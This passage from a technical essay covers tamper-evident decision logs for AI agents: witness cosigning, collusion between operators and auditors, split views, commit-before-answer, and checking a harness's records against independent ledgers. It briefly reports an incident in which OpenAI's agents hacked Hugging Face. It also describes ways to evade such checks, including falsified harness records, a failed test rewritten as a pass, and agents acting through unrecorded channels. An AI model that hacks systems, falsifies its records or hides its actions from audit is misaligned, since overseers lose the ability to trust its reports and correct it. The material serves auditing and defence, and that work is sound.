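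Accounts differ on how certain the theft was. Rowley called the key compromised, while a statement from DigiCert (2020) the next day said only that attackers may have had access to it. Böck writes in *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised* that they did. Rowley did not think the attackers had used the key, because they were running other services on the machines and seemed unaware of what they had access to. An operator can rarely prove that an intruder did not take a key, so treating it as stolen was safer.

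The damage was limited because browsers did not rely on CT2 alone. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome requires timestamps from more than one log so that a failure in any single log is not catastrophic. The Chrome team cannot tell an accident from deliberate misbehaviour and responds to almost every incident in the same way. An operator could similarly require receipts for a decision log from two parties that share no servers or administrators.

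Rowley warned that any timestamp CT2 had issued after 7 pm was suspect. This cut-off works for timestamps that someone else already had, but a thief with the key could write 6 pm on a timestamp made weeks later. To detect that, a verifier would have to check whether the certificate appears in a copy of the log from before the theft.

A participant in a 2022 discussion, *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, described how an attacker could use a key stolen from a retired log even when browsers require two timestamps. The attacker obtains a false certificate and submits it to another log just before that log shuts down. The log returns a genuine timestamp but closes before anyone monitoring it sees the entry. The attacker then forges the other timestamp with the stolen key. The two timestamps would have met Apple's rules, and all of Chrome's except the requirement for a timestamp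 from a Google log. Someone checking a decision log can avoid this problem by asking for proof that the record is in an anchored checkpoint, instead of accepting a signed promise to include it.

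## When the operator and the verifier collude

A receipt held outside the operator's reach exposes a forged log only if someone compares the two and reports the result honestly. A verifier who colludes with the operator can skip the comparison or lie about the result. The operator could already rewrite and re-sign the log without the verifier's help.

### What a dishonest verifier can do

In the earlier example, the rewritten refund log has a head of 192 instead of 37, and the firm's auditor holds an anchor for "five records, head 37". A colluding auditor can certify the new log after checking only that it is internally consistent. It can also discard the anchor so that nobody can compare the log with it later, or make the comparison and leave the mismatch out of its report.

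Discarding an anchor hides a rewritten log only if everyone who holds a contradicting copy discards theirs too, because a single surviving copy with the firm's signature is enough to contradict the rewrite. If three parties hold copies and each has an independent 10% chance of colluding, the chance that all three collude is 0.1%.

A vague false certificate, such as "the log is intact", is hard to challenge because it commits the auditor to very little. Whoever commissions the audit can require a signed report listing the number of records and the head the auditor checked, the source of each anchor, and the result of each comparison. If the auditor then certifies "five records, head 192" but a customer holds the firm's signed checkpoint with head 37, the auditor has to explain which anchors it used.

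*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) sets out a protocol for evidence about individual AI decisions that makes skipped checks easier to notice. Its verification rules distinguish a check that failed from one that could not run because an input was missing, and a check that did not run never counts as a pass. Under these rules, an auditor that had discarded its anchor would have to list the comparison as not made. A dishonest auditor could still falsify the list, but only by making a specific false statement.

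### How a split view differs from collusion

An operator can use a split view to deceive honest verifiers without an accomplice, as long as the verifiers never compare what they saw. The refund firm keeps two versions of its log and signs both. It shows the regulator the version with head 37 and the customer's lawyer the one with head 192. Each recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and truthfully reports that the log is valid.

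Collusion and split views also need different remedies. Replacing a corrupt auditor with an honest one ends the collusion, but the operator can still show different versions of the log to different parties, since the honest auditor sees only one version. Comparing checkpoints exposes this split view, but only if the people comparing them are willing to report it. A timestamping authority would date both versions without detecting the conflict, so detection requires a party that remembers what the operator showed it before.

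### How a witness checks a log

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a checkpoint only if it extends the last one that party saw. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed collecting such countersignatures before anyone relies on a signed statement. For a decision log, the procedure has five steps:

1. The operator signs a checkpoint, such as "five records, head 37", and sends it to each witness with a proof that it extends the previous checkpoint.
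2. The witness checks the operator's signature and looks up the last checkpoint it accepted from this log, say "three records, head 233".
3. It checks the proof that the longer log contains the shorter one unchanged. If the log is a Merkle tree, the proof consists of a few hashes, so the witness never sees a record.
4. If the proof holds, the witness stores the new checkpoint and returns its signature. Otherwise it refuses.
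5. The operator attaches the signatures. A verifier accepts the checkpoint only if it has at least k valid signatures from an agreed list of n witnesses.

If the firm later submits "five records, head 192", the witness refuses because it has already accepted a different head for the same five records. A witness that last checked the log at three records would also refuse, because altering record 3 changed its hash from 233 to 828.

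*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguishes witnesses that compare a checkpoint with the last one they accepted from services that only register or date it. A countersignature from such a service confirms that the checkpoint existed at a certain time, but not that it continues the same history. The proposal also requires a witness to treat a failed comparison as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry.

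A witness's first signature on a log is weak evidence about the log's past, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the one it signs. A participant in a mailing-list discussion at Sigsum (2022), a transparency-log project, called the append-only claim trivial in that case. A verifier with a single countersigned checkpoint can't tell from the signature how long the witness has been watching. The operator could have deleted records before recruiting its witnesses, so the verifier should ask each witness when it first saw the log.

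Witnesses also differ in how many checkpoints they keep. The specification *tlog witness* requires a witness to store only the latest checkpoint for each log, which is enough to refuse a conflicting checkpoint. Mih recommends keeping every checkpoint. This suits a decision log better, because a dispute may concern the log as it stood two years earlier.

### Combining many signatures into one

An operator with five witnesses can list their signatures. Syta and colleagues consider this practical for tens of witnesses and perhaps a few hundred. For larger groups they designed CoSi, which combines all the signatures into one.

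Each witness i has a private key xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. G is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from G^xᵢ to xᵢ. To sign a checkpoint S, each witness picks a random number vᵢ and sends Vᵢ = G^vᵢ to the operator. The operator multiplies these values together to get V and returns the hash

c = H(V ‖ S).

Each witness replies with rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, and the operator adds the replies to get r. The combined signature is the pair (c, r).

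A verifier multiplies the witnesses' public keys together to get X, then computes G^r · X^c. If the signature is valid, the private-key terms cancel and leave V, so hashing the result with S gives c again. Nobody can feasibly produce an r that passes without the private key of every witness in X.

Multiplying public keys together could let a dishonest witness sign on behalf of an honest one. The dishonest witness would register a public key equal to a key of its own divided by the honest witness's public key. The honest witness's key would then cancel out in the product, so the dishonest witness could produce signatures that seem to come from both. An operator who controls the witness list could use this attack to impersonate an honest witness by adding a single accomplice. CoSi prevents this by requiring each witness to prove that it knows the private key for the public key it registers.

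In tests with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds, CoSi collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. The combined signature is less than 100 bytes long when nearly all the witnesses take part. It also identifies any witnesses that didn't sign, so each verifier can apply its own rule about how many witnesses must have signed and which ones.

Syta and colleagues describe an option that lets a witness "cosign anyway" if a check takes too long, then raise an alarm later if the check fails. This weakens the guarantee. They suggest collecting two signatures, one to confirm that the witness saw the statement and another to confirm that the witness validated it. A verifier of a decision log should count only the second.

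### How many corrupt witnesses an attack needs

A witness is corrupt if it signs whatever the operator asks it to. To present a split view, the operator needs k signatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints, or 2k in total, from n witnesses. At least 2k − n witnesses must therefore sign both checkpoints. An honest witness never does that, so at least 2k − n witnesses must be corrupt.

With five witnesses and three required signatures, the firm needs only one corrupt witness to create a split view. It sends head 37 to two honest witnesses and head 192 to the other two, and the corrupt witness signs both. If only two signatures were required, the firm could get them for each head from honest witnesses alone. Requiring signatures from more than half the witnesses prevents this when none are corrupt.

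A checkpoint that every honest witness has already seen is harder to replace, because those witnesses will all refuse to sign a conflicting version. The k signatures on that version must therefore all come from corrupt witnesses.

If each of the five witnesses independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance of at least three is

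10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

The table shows the chance, at each threshold, that the operator could find enough accomplices, not the chance that it would attack. The 10% is an illustrative assumption.

| Signatures required, of 5 | Corrupt witnesses for a split view | Chance | Corrupt witnesses to replace a checkpoint | Chance | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
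| 3 | 1 | 41% | 3 | 0.86% | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.86% | 4 | 0.046% | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 5 | 0.001% | 0 |

Requiring four signatures instead of three makes a split view almost 50 times less likely. But two unavailable witnesses are then enough to delay a checkpoint. The operator might welcome the delay, because it can still rewrite records that no countersigned checkpoint covers. Mih forbids operators from presenting those records as stronger than an unwitnessed log.

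Syta and colleagues give a general rule that agrees with the formula. With 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 required signatures, f corrupt witnesses cannot create a split view, because the attack needs at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1. For f = 1,000, there are 3,001 witnesses and 2,001 required signatures, and an attack needs at least 1,001 corrupt witnesses.

### When several witnesses share an owner

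The low percentages depend on the witnesses being independent. If one company runs several of them, a single bribe, court order or break-in can corrupt them all. The next table repeats the calculation with a 10% chance of corruption for each owner instead of each witness.

| Attack on a log with 5 witnesses | Five owners | One owner runs three, two others run one each | One owner runs all five |
|---|---|---|---|
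| Split view, 3 signatures required | 41% | 27% | 10% |
| Replacement, 3 signatures required | 0.86% | 10% | 10% |
| Split view, 4 signatures required | 0.86% | 10% | 10% |
| Replacement, 4 signatures required | 0.046% | 1.9% | 10% |

If a single owner controls all the witnesses, the threshold no longer matters, and the chance of replacing a checkpoint under the four-signature rule rises from 0.046% to 10%. The chance in the first row falls, because any one corrupt owner can break that rule and there are now fewer owners to corrupt. This is another reason to avoid a threshold that one dishonest witness can defeat.

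Witnesses in existing networks can all depend on one organisation. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated computers that separate custodians keep in different places. All 15 belong to one "reputational unit", TrustFabric, the team that operates the network. The devices' open-source software and public record of firmware updates make a secret change harder, but a rule requiring signatures from ten of them would still rely on one organisation's reputation. transparency.dev wants more independent units to join.

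Witnesses with different owners can also fail together if they run the same software. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) describes a related problem in checking hardware benchmarks. An attacker who knew the supposedly random test values in advance got a result that was half wrong past four identical witnesses at once. More witnesses running the same predictable check would not have helped.

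Different keys don't prove that a witness is independent of the operator, since one party can hold many keys. AIREP requires different identities, different keys and an explicit decision by the verifier that the witness is independent. Mih calls a witness run by the operator "a replica" and gives it no weight. Syta and colleagues warn that a witness group open to anyone would let an attacker join under enough false names to reach the threshold.

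In CoSi, the party that signs the statements also chooses its witnesses. This is risky for a decision log, because that party would be the operator, who may be the suspect. The customer or regulator should approve the list of witnesses, count at most one signature from witnesses with the same owner, and write both the list and the number of signatures required into a contract before any dispute.

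Finding the witnesses may be the harder part. In April 2026, transparency.dev had test witnesses running but was still preparing its production one. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another test witness, run by a separate organisation that monitors it for outages, but the alarms don't page anyone. An operator that needs countersignatures every hour may have to recruit its customers, insurer or industry association as witnesses.

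### What honest witnesses will still sign

Witnesses check that a log is consistent, not whether its entries are true. If the refund firm pays 450 dollars but records 45 from the start, every honest witness will sign the checkpoint. In transparency.dev's example of a device firmware log, a witness can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Monitors who know the subject check that by reading the entries.

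Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses make whatever quick checks they can, such as refusing a checkpoint whose stated time is hours off. This limits how far a checkpoint can be backdated, but a witness that receives only hashes can't see the times on individual records, so it can't check them.

An operator can also avoid the thresholds by running two logs under different names. Each log is consistent with its own history, so the same five witnesses can sign both without seeing a conflict. Mih acknowledges that witnessed checkpoints don't prove a log is the operator's only one. The verifier should therefore take the log's name and public key from the contract, not from what the operator produces when a dispute begins.

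### Comparing checkpoints between users

Users can also detect a split view by comparing checkpoints with one another, which is called gossip. It needs no approved list of participants, because two conflicting signed checkpoints are evidence no matter who finds them. But gossip detects a split view only after it has happened, and only if users can communicate without the attacker interfering. Syta and colleagues regard it as a complement to witnesses, whose signatures a user can check without contacting anyone.

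*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies gossip to stored conversations with AI models. A provider could show a user's phone one version of the account's history and the user's laptop another. In VCT, a single Merkle root covers all the conversations in an account, and both the user's device and the provider sign it. To detect this kind of split, the devices fetch the latest state from the provider and pause all chats, then exchange their signed roots over an encrypted channel. If the roots differ, the provider has shown the devices different histories, and its signatures are on both roots. In a Python prototype, the comparison took about 0.31 milliseconds, excluding network delay, and longer conversations did not slow it down.

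The evidence is weaker once it leaves the user's devices. The procedure Xing and colleagues give an outside auditor accepts any two validly signed roots that differ. But the root changes with every new message, so an honest provider's roots from Monday and Tuesday would also pass. The auditor can't confirm that the devices synchronised and paused first, so a user could present two ordinary roots as proof of a fork. The auditor should also ask the provider for the sequence of updates that leads from one root to the other. An honest provider can supply it, because VCT requires providers to keep that history.

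A decision log can avoid this ambiguity because its checkpoints include the number of records. Two signed checkpoints for five records, one with head 37 and the other with head 192, are enough to prove a split view. If the record counts differ, the operator must supply a consistency proof between the two checkpoints.

Comparisons among a few users can easily miss a narrowly targeted split view. Suppose the refund firm shows a false log to just one of its 1,000 customers. If 20 customers chosen at random compare checkpoints, the chance that they include the deceived customer is only 2%. A court or regulator is the most likely target of a false version, so it should compare its own checkpoint with copies from customers and witnesses rather than rely on other people's comparisons.

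Neither design covers full collusion. Xing and colleagues exclude malicious collusion from their security analysis. If a user and a provider agree to falsify a conversation, both can sign the new root, and a court that has no earlier copy will find two valid signatures. Abak acknowledges that a compromised or colluding witness can sign conflicting heads and that AIREP can't detect this by itself. AIREP's highest assurance level needs only one accepted witness, so one corrupt witness is enough for a split view. Abak recommends adding a transparency log with independent auditing, gossip between observers, or a comparison across several separately run witnesses.

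### What changes an auditor's incentives

Cryptography can make a false audit easier to expose, but an auditor's willingness to sign one depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor and whether anyone checks its work. The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to commission yearly emissions audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

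The trial covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians re-measured a random sample of these auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The trial changed assignment, payment and rechecking together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

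Some of this should carry over to audits of decision logs. An auditor whose next contract depends on the operator has a reason to be lenient, whether it measures emissions or recomputes hashes. Logs are also easier to recheck, because a second verifier with the same records and anchors will get the same hashes, whereas a chimney's emissions may have changed by the time the second technician arrives.

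The more often a second verifier rechecks audits, the smaller the penalty needed to deter an auditor from colluding. Suppose an auditor expects 50,000 dollars of future work from the operator for hiding a mismatch, and every recheck would expose the lie. If the second verifier rechecks one audit in five, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only when being caught costs the auditor more than 250,000 dollars. If it rechecks every audit, a penalty just above 50,000 dollars is enough. Recomputing the hashes of even a large log takes seconds or minutes, so rechecking every audit is realistic.

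Other parts of the trial are harder to copy for AI systems. The regulator in Gujarat could require plants to accept an assigned auditor, but many AI operators have no regulator with that power. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign them at random, whereas few organisations can examine an advanced AI system's records. The technicians could measure the pollution directly, while someone rechecking a log usually has only the records that the operator kept.

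### How outside evaluators read AI companies' records in 2026

When an AI company lets outside evaluators read its internal records, the terms of access affect what they can find and publish. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one such investigation, which followed the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Two of the investigators worked for the evaluator METR, and the third, from the research group Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

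The investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July. To its credit, OpenAI supplied the dataset and widened it after the investigators noted gaps. But the investigators' view of the incident therefore depended on their noticing what was missing. An honest evaluator who reads a selection of records has much the same problem as a verifier in a split view, because the selection can look complete to someone who sees only those records.

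OpenAI also had the right to redact the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is useful because the evaluators saw the text before and after the redactions, but readers can't examine the redacted material and have to trust the evaluators.

Six days is a short time for this kind of work. In July 2026, METR published a post on what outside investigations of AI misbehaviour should cover and what access they might require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

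An evaluator that hopes for access to the next incident has an incentive to avoid conflict with the company. The Gujarat auditors had the same incentive with the plants that hired them. This incentive justifies safeguards, but it is not evidence that these investigators held back a finding.

To protect their own work, evaluators could ask the company on the first day for a signed checkpoint of every log within the agreed scope, including logs they don't plan to read. They could leave a copy of the checkpoint with a third party. If the company later widens the dataset, the evaluators can test whether the added records were already in those logs on the first day.

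## Finding decisions that were left out or falsely recorded

Checkpoints, witnesses and honest auditors protect only what the recorder writes. They cannot reveal whether the refund firm's recorder left out a refund or recorded one that never happened. A verifier has to compare the log with something outside it to find either problem.

A log is complete if every decision that should have a record has one. Records can be missing by accident or because someone deliberately left them out. An operator can prevent many accidental losses by storing each record before answering the agent.

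### Storing the record before answering

Suppose the firm's policy service approves a 450-dollar refund, tells the agent to go ahead, and stores the record a moment later. If the database crashes in between, the customer has the money but the log has no entry. Beshane points out that a service cannot guarantee the evidence will survive a crash if it answers before storing anything, and that no queue or background task fixes this.

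The alternative is called commit-before-answer. The service writes the record, waits for the database to confirm that it is on disk, and only then sends its decision. If the write fails, the service returns an error instead of a decision.

Shaw tested a policy service that works this way. Each run lasted 75 seconds, with about 30 requests a second. In most runs Shaw caused a fault for 20 seconds, for example by freezing the database, cutting the network or filling the disk. Shaw tested 13 kinds of fault and a fault-free control five times each, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. The program that sent the requests kept its own list of the answers, and a checker compared this list with the chain afterwards. The chain held exactly one matching record for each of the 125,112 requests that received a decision.

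Shaw also tested a setup that should lose decisions, to confirm that the checker could detect losses. The database, PostgreSQL, was set to confirm writes before they reached the disk. Killing it then lost seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one lost in each of five runs. Every chain still verified, as any shortened chain does.

Five runs per fault are too few to estimate how often a loss might occur. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, did not test power cuts, built both the system and the checker, and assumed an honest operator. Even so, the control shows that a single PostgreSQL setting, "synchronous_commit", can determine whether a crash destroys evidence. An auditor can ask to see that setting.

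### What the wait costs

In Shaw's system, each customer organisation has its own chain. Across five repetitions, one chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second, ranging from 19.4 to 63.9, while answering 99% of requests within half a second.

The limit exists because a chain can accept only one record at a time, and each record takes about 13 milliseconds. Only about 2.5 of those are spent waiting for the disk. Shaw estimates that four exchanges with the database take another 4.5, and attributes most of the rest to preparing and hashing the record. A faster disk would therefore help little, but moving the database further away could slow the chain substantially. Shaw calculates that adding 3 milliseconds to each exchange would roughly halve the rate. Separate chains don't wait for one another, and four customers together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

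Beshane measured the same choice on another computer. The prototype processed 27,193 records a second when it passed them to the operating system without waiting for the disk, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for each record to reach the disk, it processed about 242 a second, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. Adding workers only lengthened the queue, and the median delay with eight was 32 milliseconds. Beshane's signed receipts include a field showing whether the record had reached the disk, so a client can tell whether a crash might still erase it.

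A rate of 58.5 decisions a second is about five million a day, so the refund firm and most operators like it can wait for each record to be written to disk before answering. A busier operator could write several records to disk together and then answer all the requests at once. Shaw suggests this but did not measure it.

### A recorded decision may not have been carried out

Commit-before-answer can leave the log with a decision that the agent never received, if the connection fails after the service stores it. Shaw found 287 requests that had a record but no answer, and one that the service had refused even though its record survived. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those delivered, arrived after the client software's two-second timeout. None of this happened in the fault-free runs.

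The log therefore lists decisions, not actions. An entry that approves a 450-dollar refund does not prove that the customer received 450 dollars.

When no answer arrives, the client software either refuses to make the call ("fail closed") or makes it and stores a gap marker, a note that the call ran without a decision ("fail open"), depending on a setting. Shaw tested both settings with 17,810 calls while killing the database, the policy service or a cache. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded approval, and every fail-open call that ran left a decision record, a gap marker or both.

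Sixty-five calls had records showing them as both approved and unapproved, because the service recorded a decision after the client had given up waiting. An auditor who counted approved and unapproved calls separately would count these twice. The product fails open by default, so the auditor should also check which setting the operator chose.

### Why a signed log cannot show that nothing is missing

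An operator can hide a decision by keeping it from the recorder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no examination of the operator's own log can rule this out.

The proof concerns claims such as "a person approved every refund". A rule checks such a claim against the records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

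In one possible history of the refund firm, the agent makes five refunds, all with approval. In another, it makes the same five and a sixth without approval, which the firm leaves out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, down to the last signature. A rule that reads only this log would be wrong in the second history if it returned "supported" and wrong in the first if it returned "contradicted", so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

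Stronger cryptography does not reveal decisions the firm left out, because even a checkpoint held by an outsider covers only what the firm submitted. Similarly, if only the firm's records show that a person approved a refund, the firm could have created the same records when nobody had approved it.

Disproving the claim is easier, because one unapproved refund is enough. But the proof assumes that an operator may leave out actions but never invents them. Real operators and intruders can invent actions, perhaps to blame an employee, so an apparent violation in the operator's log needs confirmation from another record.

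### A claim about e-mails sent in March

The same paper applies this reasoning to an invented firm whose AI agent sends documents by email. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". That is too vague to check, so the paper first narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the exact attachment beforehand, and the firm's authorisation server must hold the approval.

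The auditor can base the verdict on the agent's log, the server's log of approvals and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings allow it to email anyone and include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| Email 19: the server logged an approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment hash | This email complied |
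| Email 23: the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no approval | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| Email 31: the agent's log names no approval, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

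The confirmation for email 23 does not count as an approval because it comes from the agent's own interface and doesn't identify anything in the server's log. It also doesn't show what the user understood or intended.

The agent's log might have dropped the fourth email in the last row, but a person could also have sent that email from the same account. If the gateway recorded which program sent each message, future cases like this could be settled.

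The finding against email 23 holds only if the server's log of approvals is complete. The firm controls all three logs, so someone there could delete a genuine approval and make it look as if the employee had skipped that step. An employee who received a signed copy of each approval could disprove the accusation.

### Looking for gaps by reading the record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor can notice omissions by carefully reading a coding agent's log. The software that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the AI model and its tools, and usually also writes the log.

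Dai and colleagues had an AI model inspect the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and quote the lines behind each verdict. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote records. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three kept only an append-only log. A model from another company repeated the inspection and also found no framework with an independent record.

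The researchers then had five harnesses run fourteen programming tasks. In each of 115 records, they removed, altered or fabricated one item. Readers saw one record at a time and did not know whether anyone had changed it.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
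| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered records. These results apply to careful alterations, which the researchers refined before the test until a strong model could not tell which of two copies was altered.

The readers were much better at explaining what went wrong in a run. With the record, the three models named the programming fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. A convincing account of a run is therefore weak evidence that its record is complete. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words. A more capable reader may notice more inconsistencies, but it cannot read messages missing from the record.

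### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues also kept a second account of every run, which they call a ledger. Software outside the harness logged each message to and from the model, each process that started and each file that changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. An item found only in the ledger suggests an omission, and one found only in the harness's record suggests an invention or alteration.

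In one test, researchers gave a harness called aider a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain flagged none of the 28 records because the harness had computed the hashes over the false text. The ledger comparison flagged all 28, but this result needs some caution because the researchers knew what they had changed.

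In a better test, the researchers fixed the rules before the runs and used a different company's model to drive the agents. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or altered items raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set, it caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions named beforehand. That number fell to one after the researchers added exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading the records. An operator that adopts this method should expect a period of adjustment before the alarms become useful.

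The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In that later set of runs, the harness rejected and left out replies in 19 of 28 runs, mostly for this reason. Its records looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they could compare them with the ledger.

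In one test, researchers asked an AI model to add false entries that the rules would not catch. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. The researchers fixed this by letting each genuine item match only one entry. A refund log needs the same restriction, because otherwise a single real payment could be matched to two recorded refunds.

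In the other test, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the false result appeared in both the record and the log of model messages. The process log still held the test's exit code, a number showing whether a program succeeded, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change. A log of model messages therefore can't replace a process log for detecting this kind of change.

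The harness did not control the ledger, but the operator did, so a dishonest operator could have changed both accounts. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The provider is a second writer, meaning a party outside the operator's control that keeps its own record of the same actions.

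### Receipts signed by the services an agent calls

Other services can also be second writers, as in Sello, Figuera's design in which the services that an agent calls sign receipts. The receipts go to the agent's owner, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, who may not be the operator. Suppose the refund firm owns an agent that another company operates. A refund sent to a payment processor would leave a receipt as follows:

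1. The agent presents an authorisation token, a signed digital pass that contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The processor checks the token's signature, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
3. The processor makes the refund or refuses it.
4. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
5. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs the encrypted version with its own.
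6. It submits the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns a proof of inclusion.

The owner later searches the log for receipts containing the token's hash. For each one, the owner checks the proof and the processor's signature, then decrypts the contents. The operator never holds the processor's signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28 milliseconds, excluding network delays. Each receipt is 467 bytes, regardless of the size of the request.

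Figuera suggests that a busy service could answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt in the background. This brings back the weakness of answering before storing, because a crash at the processor could destroy a receipt before it reaches the log. To keep the speed without this risk, the service could save the receipt to its own disk before answering and publish it afterwards.

The public log can also return only some of a token's receipts. If it holds twenty and returns ten, each of the ten will pass every check. Figuera proposes three remedies: the log can sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner can download and search the entire log, or services can submit each receipt to several logs.

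Only the owner can decrypt the receipts, which is another obstacle for an auditor who suspects the owner. But anyone with the token can find and count them, because the token's hash is not encrypted. If the owner's decision log shows five calls and the public log holds six receipts, the auditor knows to ask about the sixth. Figuera also suggests encrypting a second copy of the receipts for a regulator, but has not built this.

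### Numbering the actions on each channel

A second writer's record may also have gaps. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose putting separate recording software at the five points where an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory, or delegates a task. At each point the software numbers every action in order, so a missing record leaves a visible gap, such as a jump from 3 to 5.

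The method works only if the party hiding the action cannot control the numbering. If the refund firm assigns the numbers itself, it can leave out a refund and give its number to the next one. Sardianos and colleagues therefore keep the recording software and its keys in protected hardware that the agents cannot reach. The payment processor could also assign the numbers and return one with each refund. The verifier should then ask the processor for the latest number, because a missing final record leaves no gap in the numbers.

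*HANSARD* is a design on paper, and it leaves open whether recording at all five points is practical on a busy system. If one organisation runs all the recording software, nobody can stop it from colluding, but the design can make that organisation's records disagree with another's. *HANSARD* would require support from independent records in different organisations before anyone names a responsible party.

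### Matching two records in both directions

Suppose the refund firm's log and the payment processor's list disagree as follows:

| Refund | Firm's log (dollars) | Processor's list (dollars) | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | The records agree |
| 3 | 45 | 450 | One of the amounts is false |
| 5 | 200 | No entry | The firm invented the refund, or approved it but never paid it |
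| 6 | No entry | 300 | The firm left out the refund, or an employee paid it without the agent |

Shaw's findings are useful for refund 5. A service that stores decisions before answering will sometimes log a refund that the agent never makes, especially during a fault. Before treating the entry as false, the auditor should check whether there was an outage at that time and whether the client software left a gap marker or an error.

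To find missing refunds by checking only a sample, an auditor has to draw the sample from the processor's list. A sample from the firm's log can reveal invented refunds but not missing ones, because the missing ones aren't in the log. If the processor lists 10,000 refunds and the auditor picks 300 at random and finds them all in the log, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are missing. But if the firm hid a single refund, the sample had only a 3% chance of including it. A computer can compare 10,000 entries in moments, so it makes more sense to check them all.

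The two systems need a shared identifier for this to work, so the processor should store the decision's identifier with each payment. Without it, the auditor has to match refunds by amount and time, and could miss a third 80-dollar refund if two others were made a minute apart.

### Actions that no second writer sees

An agent may also act through a channel that nobody records. Figuera acknowledges that if an agent avoids every service that issues receipts, the owner cannot tell whether it did nothing or acted elsewhere. Numbering doesn't help, because such an action never receives a number.

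One defence is to close the other channels. Dai and colleagues confined each of their 84 later runs to a network whose only exit was the logging software, and no agent managed to connect to anything else. An operator could do the same, but an outsider would have to trust the operator's account of how it had configured the network.

Another method is to record a decision's effect instead of the route it took through the software. Whichever program orders a refund, the money has to leave one of the firm's accounts, so bank statements will show even refunds made through routes the designers never considered. The auditor still needs a full list of the firm's accounts.

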